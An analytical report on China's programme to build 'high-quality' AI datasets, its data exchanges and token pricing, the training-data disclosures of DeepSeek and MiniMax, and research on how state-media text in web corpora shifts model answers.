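The exchanges' trading totals are published irregularly, but every few months the NDA announces how many datasets Chinese organisations have built for AI. In August 2026 the count was over 126,000. It comes from a programme that runs alongside the exchanges, in which government agencies choose industries that need data, recruit firms and cities to assemble it, and then encourage the owners to sell or share it.

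The NDA calls these collections high-quality datasets. Under the official definition, a dataset qualifies if its makers have collected and processed the data, if developers can use it directly to build or train a model, and if it improves the model's performance. An official can check the processing and the format by opening the files. Confirming the improvement requires training a model on the data, and officials have reported doing that for very few of the datasets they count.

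### The plan for industry datasets

The National Data Administration (NDA) published a draft plan for industry datasets in April 2026, which CSET has translated as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The final version followed on 8 June. According to *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026), it covers 19 sectors and five newer fields. The sectors include scientific research, manufacturing, farming, healthcare, finance, education and public security. The newer fields are embodied intelligence, self-driving vehicles, biomanufacturing, marine technology and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. The NDA added social credit, the government's system of records on how far companies and people keep to the rules, to the draft's 18 sectors.

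Hoffman sees the programme as a means of political control as well as economic policy. She cites the public-security and social-credit sectors, and technical standards of August 2025 that list a "correct" viewpoint as one mark of a good dataset and exclude content that violates "socialist core values". These standards add little for public chatbots, because the CAC's rules already require developers to filter out the same kind of material. But those rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and Hoffman describes no such exemption in the dataset standards.

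The plan aims for China to have "a number of" datasets that have proved useful in practice across key fields by the end of 2028, along with model projects, leading data companies, trained staff, standards and tools. It gives no figures for this goal. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) summarises the six lines of action in the final version, and the draft gives more detail on each.

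| Line of action | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Expanding supply | Datasets for every stage from pretraining to evaluation, including recordings of robots at work |
| Labelling | Software labels data first and people correct it, while specialists label professional material |
| Quality | National standards, and test results that every region accepts |
| Use | Demonstration projects that pair datasets with working models |
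| Management | A national catalogue of datasets, and clearer rights over them |
| Value | Sales through exchanges and other channels, loans against datasets, and pricing by the token |

In the draft, the NDA proposed to "cultivate a market consensus on paying for data", which suggests that many users do not expect to pay. It asked government departments, state-owned firms and AI companies to include data purchases in their budgets. Officials can require the departments and state-owned firms to do this, so the first paying customers may well come from the state sector.

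Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) suggests that officials are struggling with intellectual property. The draft plan proposed to "appropriately expand" fair use under copyright, which would have helped developers who train on copyrighted text without permission.

### From 35,000 datasets to 126,000

The announcements form a fairly regular series. Hoffman quotes the June 2025 figures from the NDA's guidelines, and that September the NDA put the volume above 500 petabytes. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and a large laptop drive holds one or two terabytes. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives the figures for June 2026, and Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) gives those for August 2026.

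| Date | Datasets | Volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 | 11 |
| September 2025 | No figure | Over 500 | |
| End of 2025 | Over 100,000 | About 890 | 9 |
| March 2026 | No figure | About 960 | |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 | 14 |

Two of the volumes are estimates. The March figure comes from Xinhua's statement that the August volume was 89 percent higher. The end-of-2025 figure comes from comparisons with the National Library of China's digital holdings. 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (2026) puts the June 2026 volume at 547 times those holdings, and a headline linked from the same page gives 310 times for the end of 2025.

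The number of datasets nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, which is hard to explain by new work alone. In 2023, Shanghai's city government set a target of 1,000 high-quality datasets by 2025 (*立足数字经济新赛道 推动数据要素产业创新发展行动方案*). If all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China had reached that target, the total would have been 31,000, less than a third of the official count. Pilot projects also take time. Shanghai's data bureau invited applications until the end of October 2025 for projects that last two years (上海市数据局 2025, *关于征集2025年上海市高质量数据集先行先试项目的通知*).

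Some of the increase probably came from organisations relabelling data they already had. In August 2025 a group of state research institutes released national guidelines for building such datasets, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A hospital or factory could then compare its existing files with an official description. A month later, the state's industrial internet institute, 中国工业互联网研究院 (2025), wrote in *工业高质量数据集研究报告* that the concept of a high-quality dataset was still unclear for industrial data and that the grading standards were incomplete. Two provinces could therefore have counted quite different things.

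The volume is also a poor guide to how much a language model could learn. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so an average dataset of 14 terabytes would hold more than 4.5 trillion characters if it were all text. Few hospitals or factories have written close to that much text, so video, images and sensor readings must make up most of the total. A few thousand expert answers for fine-tuning a medical model might come to 15 megabytes, too little to show in the total.

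The datasets are small compared with the data that Chinese AI developers report using. The Fujian government (2026) cites the NDA's 2025 figure of 199.48 exabytes for training and inference, of which inference used 101.34. That leaves about 98 exabytes, or 98,000 petabytes, for training. The high-quality datasets available at the end of the year totaled less than 1 percent of this. The comparison is rough, because the training figure may count the same data each time a developer uses it, while the dataset total should count it once. If developers had trained on every dataset ten times, the share would still be about 9 percent.

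### Who builds them

Yu Ying, a deputy head of the NDA, gave a partial breakdown on 28 July, according to 每日经济新闻. By June, 140 pilot organisations had built datasets totalling 106 petabytes, and 72 lead firms (large companies at the centre of an industry's supply chain) had built 45 petabytes. Even if the groups do not overlap, they account for less than a tenth of the 1,565 petabytes. The announcements do not identify who built the rest.

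The lead firms matter because they can obtain data from their suppliers and customers. A notice from Jiangsu province, *关于组织开展江苏省工业和信息化领域行业高质量数据集建设先行先试工作的通知*, calls for groups of at least two organisations, preferably led by a major manufacturer or an industrial software company. Between January 2026 and June 2027, the groups are to combine machine readings and work orders with manuals, papers and patents. 潘 (2026), an official in neighbouring Anhui, argues in *"三二一"路径推动高质量数据集建设* that no single body can do this, because manufacturers have the data, research institutes have the technical skill, and the government can write standards and provide funds. A group's members may be able to use the resulting data without buying it.

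By June 2026, about 140,000 people worked in data labelling in seven pilot cities, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha. The cities had labelled more than 119 petabytes, at most 8 percent of the national volume. Plain text for pretraining needs no labels, but a system that looks for tumours in scans usually has to learn from examples marked by doctors. China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026) reports that the NDA will start further labelling pilots in 32 cities, focusing on manufacturing, healthcare and transport.

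Companies record robot data alongside the state-funded training centres. Joyful Embodied, a Fujian company, is building a site where robots repeat physical jobs around the clock while cameras and sensors record them. Buyers of such data have strict requirements. 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau of datasets that buyers want, starts with first-person video of hands handling objects. One buyer on the list wants labels that are 99 percent accurate and blurred faces. On the bureau's March list, a buyer of data on dexterous robot hands requires all sensor clocks to agree to within 16 milliseconds. With a larger gap, a model might learn to close the robot's grip before its fingers touch an object. Buyers still had to advertise for such data in 2026, which suggests that they could not find it among the 100,000 datasets already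 in the official count.

Text for language models comes from separate suppliers. In Shanghai, the state-backed company Kupasi assembles corpora for model developers, and alliances of laboratories, media groups and other organisations pool text for the same purpose. The city aims to have a "strategic corpus base" for large models that handle text, images and other media by 2028, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai turns data into growth engine* (2026). State media also prepare "mainstream values" corpora of material that reflects the official position. These collections add little to the petabyte total, but they could affect a chatbot's political answers more than thousands of hours of factory video, especially if a developer uses them for fine-tuning.

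### How few are open to buyers

The NDA began a trial of a national dataset management system on 29 April 2026. According to Hoffman, officials can use it to monitor dataset construction, owners can publish and evaluate their datasets, and users can search the catalogue. The government calls this arrangement "physically distributed but logically centralized". Owners keep the data on their own computers, and the national system holds the descriptions. A developer can therefore learn from an entry that a dataset exists and who has it, but must still negotiate for access.

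By the end of June the system had verified 578 suppliers and users and listed 1,433 datasets, about 1.2 percent of the roughly 120,000 that organisations had built. 金融界's AI-generated news item *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026) puts the number of listed datasets at over 1,700 in late August. Listings rose by about 270 in those two months, while the number of datasets built nationwide rose by about 6,000.

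The other 99 percent may still be available, since the system was new and owners can also offer datasets on an exchange, on an open-source site or through their own sales staff. But many owners probably never meant to sell. A carmaker that prepares photographs of its own production line for its own inspection model has built a dataset in the official sense, but it would be foolish to give it to a competitor. The August 2025 standards also rate specialist data from organisations' internal systems as highly sensitive, and encyclopaedias and academic papers as low, so owners have most reason to withhold the internal data that developers are short of.

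Spending on data is another sign of how many datasets find buyers. *推动模数共振，国家数据局提出加大对行业高质量数据集投入* (环球网, 2026) reports an estimate from Accenture and other firms that China's market for AI training datasets was worth 12.29 billion yuan in 2025. If all that money had gone to the 100,000 datasets in the official count, they would have earned an average of about 123,000 yuan each. The true average is probably lower, since AI companies also buy foreign datasets and data collected to order.

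The NDA does not report how many of the datasets are on sale at an exchange, how many have sold, or how many a developer has trained on. A buyer may also find a dataset in the national catalogue and contract directly with the seller, which would increase use of the datasets without involving an exchange. *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026) reports that the agency's next step is to complete the cycle of paid use, so the agency evidently considers that cycle incomplete.

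### How the official test works

By July, officials had reported test results for only 12 datasets, or about one in 10,000. These held more than 45.63 million records, an average of 3.8 million each. The testers check the data and train a baseline model, a standard model used for comparison.

In an invented example, a manufacturer has 200,000 photographs of welds, each labelled as sound or faulty. The testers first check the data for missing or duplicated files, inconsistent formatting and wrong labels. They then train a standard image model on public photographs and find that it catches 81 of 100 faulty welds that were not in its training data. After they add the manufacturer's photographs and train it again, it catches 89. The eight additional faults caught are a measure of the dataset's value to a model of that type.

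A test like this comes closer to solving Arrow's problem than a compliance certificate does, because the buyer learns how much the data helps before paying and the seller shows the data only to the tester. Under the draft plan, every region would accept the result, so the seller would need only one test.

The score would still depend on the baseline model and the test questions. A developer whose own model already catches 95 of the 100 faults may gain nothing from the photographs. Training a small image model twice takes little computing power, but measuring the effect of one corpus on the pretraining of a large language model could mean training that model twice, which takes far more. The method therefore suits narrow industrial datasets best and is less useful for the general text that chatbots need most.

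For datasets outside the tested group, the official count depends on builders and local officials judging that the data improves models. Many of these datasets may be excellent, but officials in a city that has promised to build datasets have little reason to leave out a doubtful one, and no published test would expose it.

### Pricing data by the token

The sixth line of action includes token trading, in which the buyer pays according to the number of tokens the data contains or the model uses. Liu Liehong, the NDA's head, has called the token a "settlement unit" between technology suppliers and businesses, according to 网易's *Token中文名定了:词元* (2026). Token trading is attractive because the exchanges lack a common measure for different datasets, and tokens provide one.

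For example, a developer might buy two million legal question-and-answer pairs from an advice website, each 300 Chinese characters long. According to 人民日报 (2026), a character comes to between one and two tokens. At 1.5 tokens per character, each pair has 450 tokens and the corpus has 900 million. At an invented price of 200 yuan per million tokens, the corpus would cost 180,000 yuan.

However, the number of tokens depends on the software that splits the text, which varies between developers. If the buyer's program produces 1.2 tokens per character, the same corpus has 720 million tokens and costs 144,000 yuan. A contract would need to specify whose program counts the tokens. For video, the difference could be much larger, because the count depends on how many frames the model processes and how finely it divides them.

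The seller could instead keep the corpus and charge whenever the developer's chatbot looks up an answer. At the same rate, each lookup would cost 0.09 yuan, so the seller would need two million lookups to earn 180,000 yuan. Exchanges already sell similar query services. Under the June plan, sellers would also move from selling files to selling interfaces and complete services, according to 金融界.

A price per token also doesn't reflect quality. Two answers of equal length cost the same even if one is wrong, and a seller can earn more by padding the text. The price of AI services is no guide to the value of data either, because it pays for running a model. China Telecom sells a monthly package of 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan, about 1 yuan per million. At that rate the legal corpus would cost about 900 yuan, probably less than a lawyer would charge to check a few dozen of the answers.

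On 16 June 2026 the Hanshutong data platform in Wuhan became the first to price AI data by the token, according to 证券时报. The platform had 914 participating organisations and 1,496 data products, for uses including insurance underwriting, traffic lights and logistics. Customers had made more than 150,000 data calls, or about 100 per product. The newspaper gives no token price, buyer or count of calls priced by the token, and it describes token trading as still at an early stage. If each of 150,000 calls had returned 450 tokens, at an invented price of 200 yuan per million tokens, they would have cost 13,500 yuan in total.

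## Where Chinese model developers say their data comes from

DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of China's best-known AI developers, have published accounts of the data behind their 2026 models. Both get some of it from outside suppliers under contract, and neither names an exchange as the source. It is hard to tell whether either company buys data on an exchange, because developers everywhere describe their sources in broad categories.

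### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that releases its models for anyone to download, described the pretraining data of its earlier V3 model in one sentence, saying it contained plain web pages and e-books but no synthetic data (text written by a model). Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, quotes that sentence but gives DeepSeek a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires its data.

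In its technical report on the V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) says it expanded V3's data to more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and other material. It prioritized scientific papers and technical reports, added text in more languages and, partway through training, introduced examples of software agents at work. It also removed web pages that software had produced in bulk or from templates, because training on too much machine-generated text can make a model worse.

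A purchase of ordinary size would be a tiny share of a corpus that large. The 900-million-token legal corpus in the token-pricing example would make up about 0.003 percent of it. DeepSeek would have to buy more than 350 corpora of that size to supply 1 percent of its pretraining data.

However, in its April model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) says its pretraining data includes both public internet data and data licensed from third-party providers under signed agreements. It does not name the providers or give the licensed share. The licensed data could have come from the Beijing exchange or from a direct contract with a publisher. The Stanford report quotes nearly the same two paragraphs from an earlier DeepSeek statement, so the wording doesn't show whether DeepSeek has bought more data since the government began pressing exchanges to supply AI developers.

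DeepSeek says its researchers produce question-and-answer pairs for the later training stage, by hand or with software, and that a small portion may draw on what users typed. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a general account for the public, the company adds that users can opt out. It also says it filters out violent, pornographic and possibly infringing material before pretraining, and builds special safety data to align the model with "human values". Chow noted in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company published its disclosure while Beijing was tightening oversight of the industry.

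### MiniMax

MiniMax has had to give more specific information because the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. MiniMax filled in the template for its M3 model in July. According to its *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company trained M3 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video.

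| Source | DeepSeek V4 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Public web pages, after filtering | Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and pages from MiniMax's own crawler |
| Papers and reference works | Scientific papers, technical reports and other long documents | Reference, scientific and technical material |
| Code | Yes | Yes |
| Bought or licensed data | Datasets from unnamed companies | Datasets from unnamed companies, including non-public archives |
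| Users | Possibly a small part of the fine-tuning data | Data from MiniMax's other products, but not from conversations with M3 |
| Synthetic data | The main model's own answers, corrected with the help of its specialist models | Output of its own models, and custom data from suppliers |
| Exchange named | No | No |

The closest question on the template to one about exchanges is whether the developer obtained private datasets from third parties such as private databases or "data intermediaries". This would probably cover a purchase through an exchange, but also one from a private broker. MiniMax ticked yes for text, images and video. Developers are asked to list these datasets only if they are publicly known, and MiniMax entered "N/A".

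The summary also suggests that MiniMax made little use of any single free Chinese corpus. State-backed laboratories publish some of these corpora, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's WanJuan. The template requires developers to name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of their public data of a given type, and MiniMax named only Common Crawl. If it followed the instructions, no state laboratory's corpus exceeded 3 percent of its public text. This is not certain, because many open corpora are filtered versions of Common Crawl and a developer might report them under that name.

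### How much to make of the silence

A developer that never mentions exchanges may not use them, or it may not name its suppliers. Other companies' disclosures help in interpreting the omission. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin collect the European summaries and grade them from A+ to F, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). By early August, when enforcement had just begun, they had found 39 summaries, of which MiniMax's was the only Chinese one. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requests them, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

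The lab's list has since grown to 80 summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives MiniMax and Tencent a C+ for transparency, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro gets a C, like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+. The list has no summary from Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Zhipu, which make the Qwen, Kimi and GLM models, so outsiders cannot use the same questions to compare their data sources with those of other developers. A few developers have given full answers, including the French company Pleias, which got an A+.

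MiniMax's vagueness about its sources is ordinary. It describes the sites it crawls as academic, patent, legal and government resources, among others, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) uses almost the same words. MiniMax's use of private third-party data is not unusual either. Maynard compared the summaries and found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI also reported using such data, and that they answered yes to every other question about types of source.

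If a developer's public documents don't name a data exchange, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't buy data on one. If a reader starts with a 50 percent estimate that a developer buys exchange data, and only one buyer in 20 would name the exchange in a public document, then reading a document that names none should lower the estimate to about 49 percent. The omission would mean more if buyers usually named their suppliers, but hardly any developer does. The lack of any well-publicised exchange sale to a large developer is better evidence, though not strong.

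Both developers describe the web as a main source of data, and both produce or commission much of their fine-tuning data. Web data and fine-tuning data are the two largest openings for an outside seller. Neither company describes using a marketplace, though this omission is less informative than what they do disclose.

### Text written by other models

Developers can also get training data from the output of other models, a source that competes directly with anything an exchange could sell. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. DeepSeek says that for V4 it first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding, using software tools and following instructions. The main model then wrote its own answers to questions in each field, and DeepSeek trained it to choose each next token more as the specialist would have. The main model acquired the specialists'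 skills without training on all the material used to train them.

MiniMax used its own models, including the earlier M2.7, to write examples of reasoning, code and safe behaviour for fields where real data was scarce. Its suppliers also produced custom synthetic data. Professionals in various industries helped it build datasets that reflect their work.

US companies complain that Chinese developers have also trained models on the output of American ones. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot thousands of questions and train another model on the replies, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect such replies, according to Wikipedia's article *DeepSeek*. Two months later, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the trade-policy consultant Cory (2026) described "distillation attacks"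 as a new part of China's strategy for acquiring data.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported its researchers' statement that R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, did not owe its success to training on rivals' output. The denial covers R1 but not the later models. The published accounts cannot settle the dispute. DeepSeek releases its models but keeps its pretraining and fine-tuning data private (Blankvoort and Dingemanse, 2025). American developers could check their own account records for suspicious use, but outsiders cannot see those records either.

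Distillation weakens the demand for bought data, whichever model serves as the teacher. A model can write a worked answer for a tiny fraction of what a lawyer or doctor would charge, and the developer can choose exactly which questions it answers. The technique works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. It helps much less with facts that no teacher model was trained on, such as how a particular machine sounds before it fails, so outside suppliers can still provide useful data there.

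### Chinese state media in the open web

A lot of text from the Chinese state reaches language models, but the documented route is the free web. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text in CulturaX, an open dataset made from Common Crawl. They collected about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched CulturaX's 189 million Chinese documents for long runs of words that matched these articles.

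About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3 and 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and close to the overall rate among pages about football and the weather.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages by the website they came from and found that state media supplied only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another filtered version of Common Crawl. This is consistent with the results of Waight and colleagues, who found that only 12 percent of their matches came from a known government or news website, since 12 percent of 1.64 percent is also about 0.2 percent. The two datasets and lists of websites differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but both results suggest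 that most state text in these datasets is copied material on other people's sites. A developer that blocked the websites of Xinhua and People's Daily would remove only a small part of it.

Censorship affects the same corpora by removing text before developers can collect it. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work on two encyclopaedias that developers commonly use to train language software: Baidu Baike, which is available in China but heavily censored, and Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked there. A developer that relies on Baidu Baike gets an account of events that omits some subjects.

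Li and colleagues found that the share of state and public media pages in English crawls that came from government-controlled outlets also rose, from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. With 2022 classifications of the outlets, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. Much of the recent rise came from independent broadcasters and other publishers telling crawlers not to collect their pages. Developers that want this independent journalism may have to pay for it. That would give sellers of licensed news a larger market, though publishers can also license their work to developers directly.

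### Training data or later tuning

Waight and colleagues tested whether state text in training data changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13b, a small open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, and further pretrained copies of it on different Chinese documents. One copy got government-scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same dates and topics, and a third got a random sample of other Chinese web text. All the copies then went through the same standard tuning in English, which should have affected them equally.

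The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China and compared its answers with those of the original model. If the extra training had no effect, each copy would give the answer more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

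This is good evidence of cause and effect in a small model, but weaker evidence of how big the effect would be in a large one, because the small model was trained on the articles last and on little other Chinese text. A model trained on the same 6,400 articles among trillions of tokens would probably change much less.

The researchers also tested commercial American models. They asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English, and nine annotators compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. The annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent. OpenAI had no apparent reason to tune its model to praise Beijing in only one language, so the difference more likely comes from the model's Chinese training text. The researchers acknowledge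 that some of that text may be favourable for reasons unrelated to the state.

Chinese models are harder to interpret because the same government influences both the web and the developer. Messing, who co-wrote the Nature article, repeated the tests on newer models and had a language model compare the answers of nine of them in pairs. He then ranked the nine with a method similar to chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. In a few English answers, he found stock phrases of Chinese state media, such as "whole-process people's democracy".

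The scripted articles in the Llama experiment had their strongest effect in Chinese, so a strong lean in both languages suggests a cause besides Chinese web text. One possible cause is the safety data DeepSeek adds during the later stage of training. Another is its filtering, since the CAC's rules require developers to screen out politically harmful material in every language before pretraining. Researchers could separate the two by asking a model the same questions before and after its later training. If the lean were already there before the later training, the pretraining data would be responsible.

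Refusals are the most obvious sign of control, since a model that declines to discuss a subject has usually been tuned to do so or blocked by a filter. They may be becoming less common. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examines models that interpret images, using some pictures that Chinese censors had removed from the internet, and describes a shift towards answering in terms that suit the state. Such answers are harder to detect than refusals, and they could come from either stage of training.

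None of these routes involves a data exchange. The government publishes its articles for free, other websites copy them, crawlers collect the copies, and the developer does the tuning itself. If the state wanted to influence models through the data market, selling a small fine-tuning corpus would be the more promising method. At 1,000 tokens each, the 6,400 articles in the Llama experiment come to 6.4 million tokens, which would be easy to buy or give away.

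### Where exchanges could matter

The strongest argument for the exchanges is that they could supply specialised models, which need data that is missing from the web and often need only a little of it. A developer of a diagnostic model might gain more from 50,000 labelled scans than from another trillion tokens of general text. It would also need proof that the seller had the right to sell the scans, and exchanges have procedures for that. Such a purchase could also affect general models through distillation. If a company trained a specialist model on purchased medical data and then used it to teach its general chatbot, the data would influence the chatbot without ever being in its training set. However, the fields DeepSeek names for its specialist models, such as mathematics and coding, are ones where it can produce and check much of the material itself.

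The documented supply of medical data comes directly from the health system. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one firm at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 described having free access to data on about 300 million patients a year, including complete records and more than 4,000 kinds of test. The report does not name the firm or explain how its access meets the consent rules for hospital records. If the description is accurate, the firm has little reason to pay for more data.

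Hospitals also build their own models. The president of Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital and a colleague presented results from a study that had followed 150,000 people for 15 years. One model predicted serious heart problems over ten years with an AUC of about 0.78, meaning that it gave a person who later had such a problem a higher risk than a person who did not about 78 percent of the time. The hospital already had the records, so it could train the model without buying data.

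In finance, the clearest example is the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *Data IP registration boosts Shanghai's digital economy* reports that the company behind the index registered it as a data product and more than 170 users in China and abroad have signed agreements to receive it. Some of them may use it in trading models. But an index provider can sign up customers without an exchange, and registration protects its rights but does not find it buyers.

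The closest example in robotics, from the same article, is a training product registered by a state-backed humanoid robot centre. It was built from more than ten million records and is meant to let manufacturers of different robots reuse the same data. The article does not mention a buyer. In the best-documented sale of robot data, a training centre in Hubei sold to the manufacturer AgiBot through a direct contract. In driving, the Shenzhen exchange's partnership with Xunce has produced a plan for standards but no announced sale.

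Shanghai's IP office has issued over 800 certificates for data products and puts their economic value at more than 19.5 billion yuan, counting licensing, transactions and services across the country. That is nearly eight times everything the Shanghai Data Exchange had traded by June 2024, so either most of this business takes place elsewhere, or the office counts value very generously, or both. Neither explanation is evidence that developers of specialised models are buying heavily on the exchange.

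DeepSeek's ownership could change this. Graylin, who attended the conference, reports that the company is now partly state-owned and intends to develop models that handle images and other media as well as text. It will need large amounts of data that it cannot get from web pages and code. Provincial governments already press state-controlled companies to trade on the exchanges, and a state shareholder could ask DeepSeek to do the same.

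## Why most data is sold outside the exchanges

DeepSeek and MiniMax both buy data from suppliers they don't name, and they could have made all of those purchases through ordinary contracts between companies. An executive at a Shanghai data-analytics firm told Stokols that such contracts are normal. Companies can agree terms and transfer the data themselves, the executive said, while government data is usually released through an exchange. The executive compared the exchanges to the stock market, except that "companies do not have to use it".

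Most data is sold outside the exchanges partly because sellers may not need an exchange to find buyers. A company that wants thousands of strangers to buy its shares needs somewhere for them to trade, but a hospital with 50,000 labelled scans may have ten possible customers and probably knows most of them already.

### What an exchange adds to a contract

Suppose the hospital agrees to license its scans to a developer of diagnostic software for 2 million yuan. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a paper that simulates different legal regimes for data, gives the Shanghai exchange's service fee as 2.5 percent. If the two sides close the deal there, they pay 50,000 yuan plus the cost of a compliance report, and they get a standard contract, a trading certificate and access to mediation. Most deals probably happen elsewhere because the two sides see little in this package that their own lawyers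 could not provide, and the developer has to review the data itself in any case. The fee is too small to explain why they avoid the exchange.

A developer may also value a hospital more as a customer than as a supplier of data. Ran Guo, a researcher at the Asia Society, attended data and health forums in Beijing and Shanghai in July 2026 and wrote the data section of the report by Graylin and colleagues. Guo found that technology and drug companies pay hospitals for datasets and also rely on them to bring their products into wider use. Such a developer wants a long relationship with the hospital, and buying data through an intermediary does little to build one.

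Exchanges should be most useful to companies that don't already know each other, but those companies need a good selection of products. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) reports that listings on local exchanges are often duplicated or low-quality. Because few deals take place there, companies lose confidence that the exchanges offer anything unique, which gives owners of good data less reason to list it. The commission's only precise figure on quality, that 85 percent of the data was incomplete in 2023, is for the government's free open-data websites, not the exchanges.

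He and Arcesati studied the websites of the exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guiyang and Guangzhou, along with policy documents and commentary by Chinese experts. Most of the active buyers and sellers appeared to be state-owned companies or firms with strong government connections. Officials introduced some of them to the exchange and in some cases brokered the deals themselves. He and Arcesati consider unclear ownership and pricing serious obstacles, but they call the lack of incentives to offer data "a more fundamental challenge". Their sources are better evidence of who uses the exchanges than of why others stay away. Stokols's interviews help explain why others stay away, although he quotes only a few people.

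### Why companies keep their best data

Li Yongzhuo, a lawyer who advises companies on data assets, sees a paradox in trading valuable data publicly. In *China's Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market*, an analysis for the financial magazine Caixin, he says companies refuse to sell the data that matters most to their business because competitors could use it. The data that does circulate tends to have limited commercial value.

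Even if buyers could inspect data fully before paying, companies would still have reason not to sell data that could help their competitors. A food-delivery company might earn 3 million yuan by licensing its route records, but lose far more if a rival used them to deliver faster. According to the USCC, more transactions also give platforms better data, which helps them make decisions that win more business. It therefore expects most growth in data sales to come from outside the internet industry.

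The largest platforms also have other ways to get training data. According to He and Arcesati, by 2023 Baidu, Tencent, NetEase and iFlytek all had crowdsourcing platforms, where they pay people to collect and label data to order. JD.com has since opened an exchange platform for data on robots and other physical AI, the USCC reports. A robotics company can now buy data from a private platform that specializes in its industry.

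Stokols found that private firms also fear that listing data will attract regulators' attention or give away trade secrets. In 2022 the authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan for collecting personal information illegally and excessively. The payments company Ant had to share its consumer credit data with a joint venture partly owned by the central bank. According to He and Arcesati, both companies had reportedly resisted earlier requests to share consumer data with the government. A listing on a state-owned exchange shows officials what data a company has, but commercial secrecy alone could explain most of the companies' reluctance.

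Firms that do want to sell their data may be unable to show that they are allowed to. Ding describes a local government financing vehicle (a company that a local government sets up to borrow and invest) that wanted to raise money against traffic, payment and vehicle records from its car parks in Zhejiang province. The plan stalled almost immediately over legal compliance. Li said lawyers find it extremely difficult to sign compliance opinions because few companies classified their data or removed personal details as they collected it, and regulators do not want them to add these steps afterwards.

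Even a company with clean records cannot be sure how long its rights will last. The USCC, citing a February 2026 paper by Guo, compares China's three data rights to its system for urban land, in which the state keeps ownership and others buy the right to use a plot. China eventually wrote detailed law on transferring land-use rights, but its law on data is much less settled. A firm that spends heavily on a data product therefore risks a later change in the rules.

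Trusted data spaces, where several companies can build a product or model together without seeing each other's records, are meant to remove some of these fears. Guo visited one in Shanghai that resembled an ordinary computer room with extra security, but companies were still reluctant to put their key data there. Nobody can take a copy away, so companies may still fear that a competitor will benefit from the finished model or that the security will fail. Some speakers at the forums proposed pooling data within a single industry to give companies more reason to contribute.

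Guo wrote in early 2026 in *China 5*, published by Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, that most private-sector data in China remained unused for training AI. Guo gave no figure, and nobody outside the companies could easily produce one.

### Isolating the effect of an exchange

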